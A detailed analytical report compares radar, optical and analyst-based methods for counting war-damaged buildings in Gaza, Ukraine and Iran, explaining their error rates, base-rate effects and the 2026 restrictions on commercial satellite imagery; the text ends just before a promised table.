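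UNOSAT had already assessed satellite images from 15 October 2023, although Pultarova writes that the UN had not yet begun its own satellite mapping at that time. UNOSAT's counts were far lower than the radar ones. *Assessment of physical damage caused to buildings by the war on Gaza* (2024) compares the two sets of figures. ESCWA, the UN's economic commission for Western Asia, produced it jointly with UNOSAT, the Palestinian statistics bureau and the radar team. The radar estimate for 5 January 2024 was 130,200 to 160,800 damaged buildings, while UNOSAT's count for 6–7 January was 69,146.

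UNOSAT's own total passed 130,000 in its survey of early May 2024, so the sceptics were wrong about the scale of the destruction. That total does not confirm the January radar figure, because the bombing continued during the four months between them and UNOSAT had widened its definition of damage.

ESCWA offers three reasons for the discrepancy: radar may miss small structures, the two maps had different dates, and radar can detect damage to the sides of buildings, which an overhead camera cannot see. Only the last clearly helps explain why the radar count was higher; missing small structures would lower it. The two sources agreed better on location than on totals. About 70% of the places that UNOSAT marked on 7 November 2023 also appeared as damaged on the radar map of 5 November. In the later paper, the recalculated radar data match only 53% of UNOSAT's points for the same survey, perhaps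 partly because UNOSAT had since added more doubtful cases.

The partners also laid a radar map from late January 2024 over the statistics bureau's list of 220,000 building locations. They found 94,860 of these on likely damaged footprints, whereas the radar team's low estimate, from its larger set of footprints, was 138,200. ESCWA attributes part of the difference to points that do not line up with the footprints. It also warns that the radar maps are meant for display and are "not intended for analytical" comparison with data such as building footprints, although the same document makes that comparison.

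### Two totals in September 2024

By September 2024 the gap had narrowed to 7%. The recalculated radar count for 5 September was 175,691 buildings, and UNOSAT's count from images taken on 3–6 September was 163,778.

Part of this convergence comes from a change in what UNOSAT counted. Its analysts grade a building as destroyed if at least half of it appears to have collapsed, as severely damaged if the roof has fallen in or parts have visibly collapsed, and as moderately damaged if the roof is damaged and large debris lies around it. These grades describe what an overhead image shows and are not based on structural engineering. In April 2024 UNOSAT began to include "possibly damaged" structures, a grade that its distance rule assigns automatically, and the published total rose by 39% from one survey to the next, from 88,868 to 123,706. The count in the three grades that analysts assign rose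 by less than 6%.

About a quarter of UNOSAT's September points are graded "possibly damaged". Without them, the radar count would be about 40% higher than UNOSAT's, rather than 7% higher. Both methods also tend to mark the neighbours of a destroyed building as damaged, UNOSAT's because of its distance rule and the radar method because of its 40-metre pixels. This raises the agreement between the two counts but isn't evidence that the neighbours are damaged.

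Scher and Van Den Hoek suggest two explanations for the remaining gap of about 12,000 buildings. Radar may detect damaged façades that analysts miss, or the researchers and UNOSAT may divide the city into buildings differently. They cannot tell which, because UNOSAT publishes damage as points and does not release its building footprints. False positives could also explain the gap. If about 100,000 buildings in the monitored areas were still intact, a wartime false positive rate of 12% would account for all of it.

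The choice of building list affects percentages even more than totals. Van Den Hoek told Sharp that his team and others roughly agree on how many buildings are damaged, but one publishes 60% and another 80% because the second has fewer buildings on its list. The table divides the September 2024 radar count of damaged buildings by different building totals.

| List of buildings in Gaza | Number of buildings | 175,691 as a share |
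|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' footprints, used in the radar paper | 330,079 | 53% |
| Footprints behind the radar counts published in the first months | 287,664 | 61% |
| UNOSAT's total, according to ESCWA | 283,000 | 62% |
| Total implied by UNOSAT's percentage for July 2025 | about 247,000 | 71% |
| Palestinian statistics bureau's locations | 220,000 | 80% |

For July 2025, UNOSAT reported 192,812 damaged structures, about 78% of all structures. Measured against the volunteers' footprints, the same number would be 58%.

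Scher and Van Den Hoek also combined the two sources. They counted more than 214,000 buildings that either source had marked as damaged by the end of their study, 12% more than radar alone and 31% more than UNOSAT. The combined count should include damage that only one source detects, such as ruined farmhouses missed by radar and broken façades missed by the analysts. But it also includes both sources' false alarms, and it may count one building twice where a UNOSAT point falls just outside the building's outline.

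### Damage that analysts cannot see from above

The radar method uses UNOSAT's points as reference data, but nobody has checked those points on the ground in Gaza. The best evidence on how much damage such points miss comes from the January 2010 earthquake in Haiti, where survey teams could go in afterwards.

The World Bank's *2010 Haiti Earthquake* describes two rounds of counting. In the first, a handful of analysts spent a few days with satellite images at 50 centimetres per pixel and found about 5,200 destroyed or severely damaged buildings in Port-au-Prince. In the second, more than 600 volunteer experts examined aerial photographs at 15 centimetres per pixel and found close to 30,000. The second figure includes several surrounding towns, so comparing the two totals overstates the effect of sharper images. The World Bank estimates that the satellite count was about a quarter of the aerial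 one. It attributes the gap to the coarser images, the haste of the first round, and destruction so dense that analysts could not tell buildings apart.

The aerial count was also too low. Engineers on the ground found many "pancaked" buildings, whose upper floors had dropped onto the storey below and left the roof in one piece. In machine learning terms, the volunteers had high precision and low recall. Over 90% of their labels were right, but they counted only about half as many buildings as the joint assessment by the World Bank, the UN and the EU, which used field surveys to correct for hidden damage. The Earth observation magazine EOmag put the final number of destroyed or very heavily damaged buildings at almost 60,000.

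Lemoine, Corbane and colleagues (2013), in *Intercomparison and validation of building damage assessments*, compared two satellite-based maps of damage in Haiti with the joint assessment's map, which was made from aerial photographs. They also checked the aerial map against a complete ground survey of buildings. They concluded that the satellite maps showed the true damage rather poorly, while the aerial photographs gave a realistic picture of where the damage was and how severe it was.

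Scher and Van Den Hoek cite a more specific figure, that UNOSAT's data missed 26.8% of damaged buildings at one site where the data had been validated. The figure comes from *Damage Patterns in Port-au-Prince during the 2010 Haiti Earthquake* (Wood, Rathje and colleagues, 2011), so it is more evidence about the same disaster, not a second case. If the rate held in Gaza and every UNOSAT point were correct, the true total for September 2024 would be about 224,000 buildings, well above both published counts.

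The 26.8% rate may not hold for Gaza. An earthquake often crushes a weak ground floor under an intact roof, whereas a bomb usually comes through the roof and leaves a hole that an analyst can see. UNOSAT's analysts also had weeks for each Gaza survey instead of days, and they looked at the same streets again every few months. But blast waves tear off façades and crack columns at some distance from the crater, and this damage, like a crushed ground floor, can't be seen from above. The rate for Gaza could be lower or higher, and only a ground survey could determine it.

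Some radar detections that look like false alarms when compared with UNOSAT's points may be real damage that the analysts could not see. But the recall of 74.8% covers only damage visible from above, so it does not measure how much of the hidden damage the radar finds.

### Testing each pixel against its own history

*Unsupervised detection of building destruction during war* (Racek, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents another label-free method that uses the same satellite data. It compares each image with the previous one, taken 12 days earlier, so it needs only one image after an attack. For each pixel, the method calculates how much coherence changed from one period to the next and fits a smooth trend through these changes, using the median because a few large jumps hardly affect it. It estimates the pixel's normal noise in a similarly robust way, from the distances between pairs of observations.

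The result is a p-value, the probability that ordinary noise would produce a drop at least this large. If a pixel's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and its value falls 0.3 below the trend, the p-value is about 0.001. To judge a whole building, the researchers take the harmonic mean of its pixels' p-values, weighted by how much of each pixel the building covers. If a building covers two pixels equally and their p-values are 0.001 and 0.5, the harmonic mean is 2 ÷ (1/0.001 + 1/0.5), or about 0.002. This is far lower than the ordinary average of 0.25, so one badly damaged corner is enough to flag a building.

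The method did very well on the August 2020 explosion in Beirut's harbour, which has field-checked damage labels. Recall was 96% and precision 86% on a test set in which 1% of the buildings were destroyed. But only 22 buildings were labelled destroyed, and they were large harbour buildings that are easy to detect. In central Mariupol, which had 93 labelled buildings, recall fell to 43% and precision to 80% with the threshold from Beirut. Tuning the threshold to Mariupol's labels raised recall to 62% but lowered precision to 69%. Racek and colleagues therefore advise against using the method to find a few destroyed buildings scattered across a large area.

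In Gaza, they compared only overall percentages with UNOSAT's, because very many of UNOSAT's coordinates did not match a building footprint. They estimated that 4.3% of buildings were destroyed by late November 2023, against UNOSAT's 4.4%. By the end of March 2024, their estimate was 10.7% and UNOSAT's was 15.4%. These percentages cover only destroyed buildings, so they are not comparable with the 57.9% for all damage.

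The researchers attribute the shortfall to a strict threshold, chosen to limit false alarms. In the periods before the war, the method wrongly flagged only 0.021% of buildings, or about 36 out of 172,916. The design may also contribute. Coherence between consecutive images drops only in the period when a building is hit, so if the drop is too small to pass the threshold, later comparisons won't reveal the damage. Scher and Van Den Hoek compare every later image with pre-war ones, so they can still detect a ruin the week after missing it.

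### Learned models on top of radar

A label-free method still needs an accurate baseline for normal conditions. Geiß, Andersch and colleagues (2026) also mapped damage in Gaza from lost coherence in *Sentinel-1 coherence loss analysis for damage assessment in conflict areas*. They classed 31% of structures as having "major damage" before the war, and most of these are presumably false alarms. They classed more than 80% of structures as severely damaged or destroyed by mid-2025, while UNOSAT's analysts put about 48% in those two grades in July 2025. Geiß and colleagues report validating their results against UNOSAT's data, but the two sets of grades evidently have different meanings.

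Other researchers have begun to add trained models. Sica and colleagues trained a neural network to predict coherence from the brightness of two radar images, without the phase. Brightness data are easier to obtain and process, and the network performed well on landscapes from Italy to the Atacama desert. They did not test it on war damage. Their analysis suggests that detecting such damage would be difficult, because brightness does not directly reveal most causes of lost coherence. A network trained on peaceful scenes may also simply predict the coherence that a city usually has.

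In *InSAR+*, Barthelme, Scher, Van Den Hoek and colleagues (2026) train a model on Gaza's coherence record, optical images, weather data and building density. They add embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise an image, produced by a large model pre-trained on satellite data. The available training labels, from UNOSAT, show only that damage occurred at some point between two surveys two or three months apart. The team therefore uses multiple instance learning. It groups all radar dates between two surveys into one bag and labels the bag as containing at least one date that shows damage, and the model must infer which.

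Training a model on UNOSAT's damage points could make the radar maps more accurate in places where coherence alone is unreliable, such as the edges of farmland. But the original radar rule did not use UNOSAT's data, so the two counts could serve as a rough check on each other. A model trained on UNOSAT's points will tend to reproduce their omissions, so its agreement with UNOSAT is weaker evidence that either is right.

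## Ukraine: mapping damage across a whole country

Ukraine has about 15 million buildings larger than 50 square metres, too many to inspect by eye, while Gaza has roughly 300,000 buildings in total. Ballinger (2024), in *Open Access Battle Damage Detection via Pixel-Wise T-Test on Sentinel-1 Imagery*, puts the cost of photographing the whole country once at very high resolution at $13.9 million, and in many regions clouds would hide the ground more than half the time. UNOSAT's analysts covered 18 areas and marked 16,548 damaged places in them. A national total therefore depends on a method that works in thousands of towns and villages that no analyst has checked. Because most of Ukraine's buildings are intact, even a small error rate on intact buildings produces a very large number of false alarms.

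Two research teams have published such methods. Both run on Google Earth Engine, a cloud service, and use free Sentinel-1 radar images. They use only the brightness of the echo because Earth Engine doesn't supply the phase data needed for coherence. One advantage of brightness is that it keeps the original 10-metre pixels. A coherence map has 40-metre pixels, and 98% of the buildings in Ballinger's test data are smaller than one of those.

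### Comparing brightness before and after

A standing house often returns a strong echo, because the pulse bounces off the ground and then off the wall, back towards the satellite. Rubble scatters the pulse in all directions, so the echo weakens when the house collapses. A warehouse with a flat roof may do the opposite, since the intact roof reflects most of the pulse away from the satellite. Ballinger's method, the pixel-wise t-test, therefore looks for a change in either direction and compares it with the pixel's usual variation. The common form of the t-test is:

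*t* = (mean after − mean before) ÷ √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations before and after, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of images. The "before" period is a full year (about 30 images) so that it includes every season. The "after" period is two months (about 5 images).

Suppose the echo from a house averages −6.0 decibels before the war and −7.5 afterwards, with a standard deviation of 1 in both periods. The bottom of the fraction is √(1/30 + 1/5), or 0.48, and *t* is −3.1. At a railway station, where trains come and go, the standard deviation might be 3, and the same fall in brightness gives a *t* of only −1.0. Ballinger recommends a cutoff of 1.63 in either direction for Ukraine, so the test flags the house but not the station.

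The satellite passes over each place in two directions and records two polarisations, which are orientations of the returning wave. Each pixel therefore has four values of *t*. The method keeps the largest absolute value for each pixel and averages these over the building's footprint. A cutoff of 1.63 is lenient, because an unchanged pixel would exceed it by chance about 11% of the time in a single test, and more often when the method picks the largest of four.

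Ballinger tested the method on 633,199 labelled building footprints in 12 cities: eight in Ukraine, two in Syria, one in Iraq, and the Gaza Strip, counted as one city. UNOSAT's analysts marked only the damage points by hand, though Ballinger describes the footprints as manually labelled. A Microsoft model drew the footprints, and a computer matched each damage point to any footprint within 10 metres. Every unmatched footprint counts as intact, including those of damaged buildings that the analysts missed.

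### Why a good ranking can give a wrong total

Ballinger reports an AUC of 0.88 for the eight Ukrainian cities together and 0.81 for Gaza. AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen damaged building scores higher than a randomly chosen intact one, so random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect method would give 1.

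AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a snowfall raised every building's score by one point, the AUC would stay the same, but many more intact buildings would pass the cutoff. AUC also doesn't depend on the base rate. In Kharkiv, where 0.85% of the buildings were damaged, AUC was 0.82 for the whole city and 0.83 for a sample with equal numbers of damaged and intact buildings. Precision was 25% for the whole city and 84% for the sample.

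| Place | Buildings damaged | AUC | Precision | Recall | Flagged total against UNOSAT's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernihiv | 3.25% | 0.88 | 46% | 55% | 20% too high |
| Kharkiv | 0.85% | 0.82 | 25% | 32% | 28% too high |
| Gaza | 33.88% | 0.81 | 53% | 82% | 55% too high |
| Lysychansk | 7.42% | 0.77 | 50% | 48% | 4% too low |
| Mariupol | 31.42% | 0.72 | 59% | 86% | 46% too high |
| Sievierodonetsk | 24.32% | 0.72 | 49% | 92% | 88% too high |

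*All but the last column come from Ballinger. The last is recall divided by precision. Ballinger weights precision and recall by building area, so it compares areas rather than numbers of buildings.*

Lysychansk has a lower AUC than Chernihiv but a far more accurate total. Mariupol and Sievierodonetsk have the same AUC, but one total is 46% too high and the other is 88% too high. These conditions are also favourable, because Ballinger chose each city's threshold using that city's own labels, and most Ukrainian towns have no labels.

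The combined figure of 0.88 also needs careful interpretation, because it is at least as high as the score for any of the eight cities, which average 0.80. Pooling probably raises the score by adding easy comparisons, such as between a ruin in Mariupol and an intact house in Kharkiv, far from any fighting. The pooled score therefore partly measures whether the method can tell a devastated city from a mostly intact one.

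### A classifier trained on UN labels

The other team, from ETH Zurich, the University of Zurich and the International Committee of the Red Cross, trained a random forest of 50 decision trees on examples of damage (Dietrich, Peters and colleagues, 2024, *An open-source tool for mapping war destruction at scale in Ukraine*). The model uses 28 numbers per pixel, made up of seven statistics (minimum, maximum, mean, median, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis) for each of the two polarisations in each of two periods. Skewness measures how lopsided the values are, and kurtosis how extreme the outliers are. The first period is always the year from February 2020, and the second is the three-month window being checked for damage.

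The labels come from 10,934 places that UNOSAT's analysts graded as destroyed or severely damaged. Windows before the invasion of 24 February 2022 count as intact and those after the date of UNOSAT's image count as damaged, so each place supplies examples of both classes. As in the Syrian study, the researchers discard the windows in between.

They trained the model on the four areas with the most labels (Mariupol, the towns north-west of Kyiv, Rubizhne with its neighbours, and Volnovakha) and tested it on the other 14. This test is harder and more useful than the one Mueller and colleagues used in Syria, which mixed training and test patches from the same cities. Ballinger notes that AUC in Raqqa fell from 0.87 to 0.58 when that team trained its network on Aleppo alone.

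At a threshold of 0.5, the Ukrainian model found 84.6% of the damaged test examples with a precision of 67.1%, and wrongly flagged 22% of the intact ones. Dietrich and colleagues considered this too many false alarms for practical use, so they raised the threshold to 0.655 to meet a target of 90% precision. This cut the false positive rate to 2.7% but also reduced recall to 46.5%.

The researchers also ran Ballinger's t-test on the same examples. Its recall was 76.3% and its precision 61.9%, both lower than their own model's at a threshold of 0.5, even though Ballinger had used two of the test cities to choose his cutoff. They report an "AUC" of 81.3% for their model and 75.7% for the t-test, but these are not comparable with Ballinger's figures because each is the average of recall and the share of intact examples left unflagged at one threshold (for their model, (84.6 + 78.0) ÷ 2 = 81.3).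 A true AUC does not depend on the threshold, but their model's reported figure drops to 71.9% at a threshold of 0.655.

### Four hundred thousand buildings

Dietrich and colleagues estimate that more than 400,000 Ukrainian buildings, or 2.7% of those larger than 50 square metres, were probably damaged in the first two years of the full-scale war. The model's false positive rate is also 2.7%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 405,000 of 15 million intact buildings, enough to account for the entire national total.

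The target precision of 90% does not prevent this, because it applies to a test set in which, judging by the published scores, about 35% of the examples were damaged. Suppose that 2% of Ukraine's buildings, or 300,000, were truly damaged. If the model performed as it did on the test set, it would correctly flag 139,500 of them and wrongly flag 396,900 undamaged ones, for a precision of 26%. At the looser threshold of 0.5, it would wrongly flag more than 3 million.

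Forman's correction, which subtracts the false positive rate from the flagged share, would put the number of damaged buildings at about zero, but UNOSAT's analysts had seen thousands of them. The false positive rate from the test therefore can't be the rate for the national map. In the test, the researchers took the highest score among nine pixels around each point, which makes a false alarm more likely, while for the map they averaged the scores over each building's footprint.

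They also removed any building that the model had flagged in the year before the invasion. This excludes places that change every year, such as a shed at the edge of a ploughed field. The filter can't remove a one-off change during the war, and a building counts as damaged if it exceeds the threshold in just one of eight three-month windows. If each intact building had an independent 2.7% chance of a false alarm in each window, about 20% of them, or some 3 million, would be counted as damaged. The actual number counted as damaged is far smaller, so the averaging and the filter must remove most false alarms.

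It is uncertain how many false detections remain. The map flags only 2.7% of buildings over the two years, so the false positive rate can't be much higher than that. But a rate of 1% would still mean about 150,000 false detections, more than a third of the total.

In badly damaged places, the model probably counts too few damaged buildings. The strict threshold missed more than half of the damaged test examples, and its count for the test set would have been only about half the true number. In Bakhmut and its surroundings, the model flagged 42.6% of buildings, the highest share among local districts with more than 10,000 buildings. False alarms can explain little of that, and the true share may well be higher. The same threshold can therefore undercount damaged buildings at the front and overcount them in the west of the country.

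Dietrich and colleagues let users move the threshold with a slider on their online map. They suggest a high setting for regional statistics and a low one for finding individual damaged buildings that others have overlooked, but they say the method cannot confirm damage to any single building. Ballinger likewise recommends using his test to direct analysts and survey teams to places worth checking. His map colours each pixel by its estimated probability of damage, but that estimate is based on the labelled cities and is probably too high for an untouched village.

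### False alarms and missed damage

In the damaged cities, most of Ballinger's false alarms lie close to real damage, at a median distance of 31 metres from the nearest damaged building, compared with 175 metres for buildings that the test correctly leaves unflagged. The likely causes are the same as in Gaza: shared pixels, rubble, and façade damage missing from UNOSAT's labels. These errors make the edges of a damaged district less precise on the map. False alarms far from the fighting have other causes.

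Snow and water change how strongly a roof or yard reflects radar. Ballinger's reference year includes a winter, but radar readings from a snowy January and February can still differ from the year's average. Dietrich and colleagues trained their model on time windows from every part of the year before the war, so its training data included winter changes labelled as harmless.

The model marked fields around Chernihiv as damaged because crops grow, ripen and disappear. The researchers removed these false detections by keeping only pixels that overlap a building footprint. But some footprints are wrong, because Microsoft's model had outlined shipping containers in Odesa, boats in Zaporizhzhia and aircraft at Hostomel airport as buildings. Removing the containers may well register on radar as a destroyed building. Trenches and gun positions also disturb the ground, and the footprints exclude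 most of them, but not those close enough to a house to share its pixel.

Construction is harder to exclude, since it happens where the buildings are. Dietrich and colleagues used 2020 as the baseline for every comparison, so by early 2024 the model could mistake more than three years of extensions, new roofs and demolitions for war damage. They found evidence of this when they compared their results with the World Bank's damage costs by region. The two distributions matched fairly well near the front, but the model found much more damage than the World Bank in regions far from it. The researchers conclude that building work and other peaceful changes account for most of the detections there.

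The researchers also compared types of building, using the 1.8 million whose function volunteers had recorded. The model flagged 3.6% of homes, 3.6% of medical buildings and 5.0% of industrial buildings as damaged, and the researchers saw no clear sign that the war had hit some types harder. False alarms would tend to make these shares more alike, so the figures are weak evidence about what Russian forces aimed at.

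Missed damage is just as hard to count. After a building is destroyed, its radar echo can brighten, fade or stay about the same, depending on the satellite's direction and the building's shape. Small buildings are a particular problem. The model completely missed some destroyed ones in Chernihiv, and the national count leaves out more than 11 million footprints of 50 square metres or less. The model also had no training examples of moderate damage, and it learned little about broken façades because its labels came from overhead images. If fire guts a flat but leaves the walls and roof standing, neither radar nor an overhead photograph is likely to show the damage.

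Tests on natural disasters suggest that free satellite images are better at revealing damage in a shelled front-line town than a missile strike on one house in Kyiv. *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (2025) covers 16 disasters, using Sentinel-1 radar and Sentinel-2 optical images. When the training data included other parts of the same disaster, the damage score was 0.96 out of 1 for a wildfire in Santa Rosa, California. It was zero for an earthquake in Mexico, because the damaged buildings were small and scattered across a dense city. Even people could not see the damage at that resolution.

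The disaster models learned from whole scenes, in which burnt or flooded ground has a distinctive colour. Dietrich and colleagues judged each pixel in Ukraine separately, and adding Sentinel-2 images made their results slightly worse. More elaborate models did not solve the resolution problem. On disasters absent from the training data, a simple network did better than two large models that other groups had pre-trained on satellite images.

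### Other national estimates

Scher and Van Den Hoek, who made the Gaza radar maps, published a nationwide study of Ukraine in 2025. It compares coherence during the war with coherence before the invasion, which gives a third estimate from a different radar signal. It should be more sensitive to slight damage than the brightness methods. But coherence also fades over vegetation, and a method that could not monitor 14% of Gaza's buildings will probably have more difficulty with Ukrainian villages set among gardens and fields. Even the 1.2% false positive rate that the team measured in Gaza before the war would mean 180,000 false detections among 15 million buildings.

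In February 2023, *The Economist* combined Ballinger's radar test with fires detected by NASA satellites to make a national map. The fire data help outside towns, where radar detects less, and radar still works when clouds hide fires. FlowingData's *Using satellite imagery to assess the damage in Ukraine* (2023) quotes the magazine's findings that fighting had reached 14% of municipalities and damaged nearly half the built-up area in the worst-hit cities. Neither figure is a count of buildings, and a municipality may be included in the 14% even if almost all its houses are intact.

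The World Bank's third assessment of Ukraine, prepared with the Ukrainian government, the EU and the UN, counted housing units rather than buildings. It found 2,106,920 damaged by December 2023, of which 547,010 were destroyed, 679,382 had medium damage and 880,528 had minor damage. This total and the satellite estimate of 400,000 damaged buildings cover different things, although the ratio of about five homes per building sounds plausible for a country with many apartment blocks. The satellite estimate includes shops, factories and barns, leaves out small houses, and covers two more months. The official total includes minor damage, such as broken windows, that radar at this resolution would miss.

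The satellite map assesses occupied and government-held land in the same way, whereas Ukrainian inspectors can visit only government-held land. The World Bank still attributes 12% of the damage cost to Luhansk region, nearly all of which Russia occupied at the time, so part of the official figure must also rest on indirect evidence.

Even an exact count of damaged buildings would be a poor measure of how many people had lost their homes. Ballinger combined his damage maps with estimates of the pre-war population. About 1,000 damaged buildings corresponded to roughly 8,000 residents in Popasna, a town mainly of single-family houses, and to 40,000 in Gaza City's Rimal neighbourhood.

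### Violence missing from news reports and from satellite images

Researchers who study wars across whole countries have mostly relied on databases of events compiled from news reports. In September 2026, a team from the University of Zurich and ETH Zurich proposed in *Nature* that researchers systematically combine such reports with satellite data. News.at's *Forscher wollen Konflikte mit Satellitendaten analysieren* (2026) summarises the argument. Journalists concentrate on deaths, so their reports often leave out the destruction of homes, crops and infrastructure, and they cover some places better than others. Satellites record the exact place and date of physical damage, whether or not a reporter is present. But satellite data don't explain what happened, and they may show no trace of a massacre carried out with rifles.

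The team's first example is the persecution of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar, in 2017. Death counts suggest that the violence subsided after a week, but satellite data show that the destruction of villages and livelihoods went on for months. A researcher would have needed both sources to know how long the campaign lasted and to have a record of the killings.

The source of damage data can also change estimates of economic harm. The Living Library's *Using Remotely Sensed Data to Assess War-Induced Damage to Agricultural Cultivation* describes a study of Ukrainian farming in which the predicted effect of the war was three times larger when damage was measured from images than when it was measured from media reports.

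For Ukraine, the Zurich team combined data on destroyed buildings with records of which side controlled each area. They found that Russian forces destroyed significantly more buildings when they captured territory than Ukrainian forces did when they retook it. Death counts alone would not have revealed this pattern. The comparison needs care because buildings that Russian shells destroyed during the advance could not be destroyed again when Ukrainian forces returned, and Russian troops left some areas, including those around Kyiv, without a final battle for the towns.

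## Iran in 2026: counting damaged buildings when satellite images were withheld

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded with missiles and drones against Israel and US bases in the Gulf states. A truce began on 8 April. Fighting later resumed, so researchers' and officials' counts from that April cover only the first forty days. Strikes hit cities across a large country where most buildings stayed intact, so mapping damage in Iran is more like mapping it in western Ukraine than in Gaza.

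Few outsiders could check anything on the ground. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that Iran had blocked most Western media and nearly all communications since January, and that Gulf governments were detaining people to try to suppress pictures of drone attacks. Newsrooms and aid groups therefore relied heavily on commercial satellite images, but US companies began withholding these images a week into the war.

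### Four months without images

Planet Labs, a California company with more than 200 satellites, photographs most of the Earth's land once a day and normally delivers the images almost immediately. On 6 March it began delaying new images of the Gulf states by 96 hours. This first delay did not apply to Iran, according to AFP's *Leading satellite firm to hold back Gulf state images* (2026). Three days later, Planet extended the delay to 14 days and included Iran, according to a notice described in CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026).

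On 4 April Planet announced that it would withhold all images taken since 9 March, probably until the conflict ended. It told customers that the US government had asked every satellite imagery provider to do the same (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). Planet would still release individual images for urgent needs or in the public interest.

Planet said the 14-day delay was its own decision, but three industry sources told Breaking Defense that US officials had quietly urged companies to limit access (*Nowhere to hide*, 2026). Vantor, the other large US supplier, said the government had not contacted it and that it was applying its own long-standing rules. US law allows the government to order licensed companies to withhold images, a power known as shutter control, but according to CJR it has never formally done so. A formal order would have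 to cover the smallest area and the shortest period necessary, while a voluntary arrangement has no such limit. Companies also have a financial reason to agree to a request, since some operators earn as much as 59% of their revenue from US defence and intelligence customers, according to a *New York Times* investigation summarised in *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (Рудич, 2026).

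Planet said it withheld the images because an adversary might use them to target allied forces and civilians. The images could also help Iran assess battle damage, since a picture of a radar still standing after an attack would give it a reason to fire again. Sam Lair, who studies weapons proliferation, told CJR that a two-week delay already "solves the targeting problem" and that he was not sure an indefinite delay did. His argument works for targets that move, such as ships, aircraft and mobile launchers, but it is weaker for damage assessment, because a two-week-old image still shows whether a hangar has collapsed.

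A better objection to withholding the images is that Iran had other sources. It published its own satellite images of damage to US bases, and in May the US sanctioned three Chinese firms for supplying Iran with imagery. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any US company.

Journalists objected that they lost the images when they most needed them to test official claims. On the first day of the war, a missile hit a school in the southern city of Minab, killing 156 people by the local prosecutor's final count. Early satellite images helped newsrooms show that the US had probably fired the missile, a finding the Pentagon initially disputed. The investigator Benjamin Strick told CJR that independent checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, and that reporters were now "being asked to trust state claims". Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at the investigative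 group Bellingcat, said in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) that his team had to qualify its findings more carefully without recent images.

The restrictions also affected humanitarian work. Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) notes that they covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, where satellite images help to assess civilian damage. Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* video that warned that the restrictions could harm assessments of displaced people's needs and the safety of their camps. Emily Tripp, who directs the conflict watchdog Airwars, told CJR she worried that investigators' accounts of civilian harm were coming to be believed only when backed by expensive satellite images.

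In early July Planet restored access to the images it had withheld. Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026) reports that it released roughly 250,000 high-resolution images. On 5 July the trade publication SatNews described this as the end of the restrictions, but reports from November again describe limits on images of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon. Those reports do not make clear whether Planet had reimposed its limits or never fully lifted them. By early December the House Intelligence Committee had asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026).

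### Free radar data

The US restrictions did not apply to Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites. Scher and Van Den Hoek, who had used them to map Gaza, published their first results for Iran on 13 March. They compared radar images from before the war with images from 2–10 March. The Washington Post reported that they had found widespread damage in Tehran and Shiraz, and more than 40 damaged structures in the port of Bandar Abbas. The researchers warned that their method does not work well in farmed, vegetated or undeveloped areas and was probably missing smaller instances of damage.

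The Conflict Ecology lab at Oregon State University completed its nationwide assessment of building damage in Iran on 17 April. Its *Building Damage Assessment Portal* (2026) describes an automatic process for detecting drops in radar coherence and comparing them with building footprints from a public map database. The lab adapted the process from its work in Gaza and Ukraine, and calls the results preliminary. In Gaza, the method used a fixed statistical rule rather than a trained model.

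The resulting estimate was at least 7,645 buildings damaged or destroyed between 28 February and 8 April, including 60 educational and 12 health facilities. Bloomberg published the figure, which other outlets then repeated. EAMENA, a project on threatened archaeology, used the same satellites for a narrower purpose. Its *Iran's Endangered Urban Heritage* presents radar monitoring of the historic centres of Tehran, Isfahan, Kermanshah and Sanandaj.

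Bellingcat released a map of possible damage in Iran and the Gulf, based on the brightness t-test that Ballinger had developed and tried in Ukraine. For each pixel, the map gives a range that contains 99% of the pre-war readings. Readings over one warehouse in south-western Tehran fell consistently outside this range from 14 March. A single reading outside the range is weak evidence of damage, because about one in a hundred would fall there even if nothing had happened.

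Bellingcat's *When Satellite Imagery Goes Dark* warns that a high damage probability on its map does not make damage certain, and advises users to check it against photographs, video or other satellite images. The map gets new data only once or twice a week. Damage also has to be fairly large to appear. The map shows damage to a warehouse roof burnt at Al Udeid air base in Qatar and to a fuel tank at Fujairah in the United Arab Emirates, but it does not readily show drone damage to the side of a high-rise.

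Bellingcat cites an AUC of 0.87 for the method, measured on more than two million buildings in 30 cities in Gaza, Ukraine, Sudan, Syria and Iraq. As in Ukraine, a high AUC does not show how many of the flagged buildings are damaged. Bellingcat also argues that the method avoids the problem of a model failing in a new place, because it compares each pixel only with its own past. This is true of the comparison, but people still have to choose how large a change counts as damage, and they chose it using cities that were often far more heavily damaged than Iran's.

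Bellingcat suggests looking for clusters where the estimated probability of damage is high and comparing them with maps of likely targets, such as barracks. This is a sensible way to reduce false alarms, since damage is more common at such sites, but users will tend to find military damage and overlook damaged homes.

### Comparing buildings with civilian units

By 10 April, the Iranian Red Crescent had estimated that 125,630 civilian units were damaged, including about 100,000 homes and 23,500 commercial units. This total is about 16 times the radar count. *Civilian Casualties and Housing Damage in Iran*, from the National Iranian American Council (NIAC), a US advocacy group, gives both figures.

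The real gap is wider, because the radar count includes military buildings, which the Red Crescent's excludes. Bloomberg examined 2,816 damaged buildings in Tehran and linked 32% to the military, 25% to industry, 21% to civilian use, 19% to commerce and 2% to government. If the same shares applied nationwide, 40% of the 7,645 buildings in the radar count, or 3,058, would be civilian or commercial. The Red Crescent's total is 41 times that number, or 25 times if industrial buildings are included.

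Part of the explanation is that one building can contain many units. The table shows how much this alone could explain, assuming every unit in a damaged building is damaged and no other building is affected.

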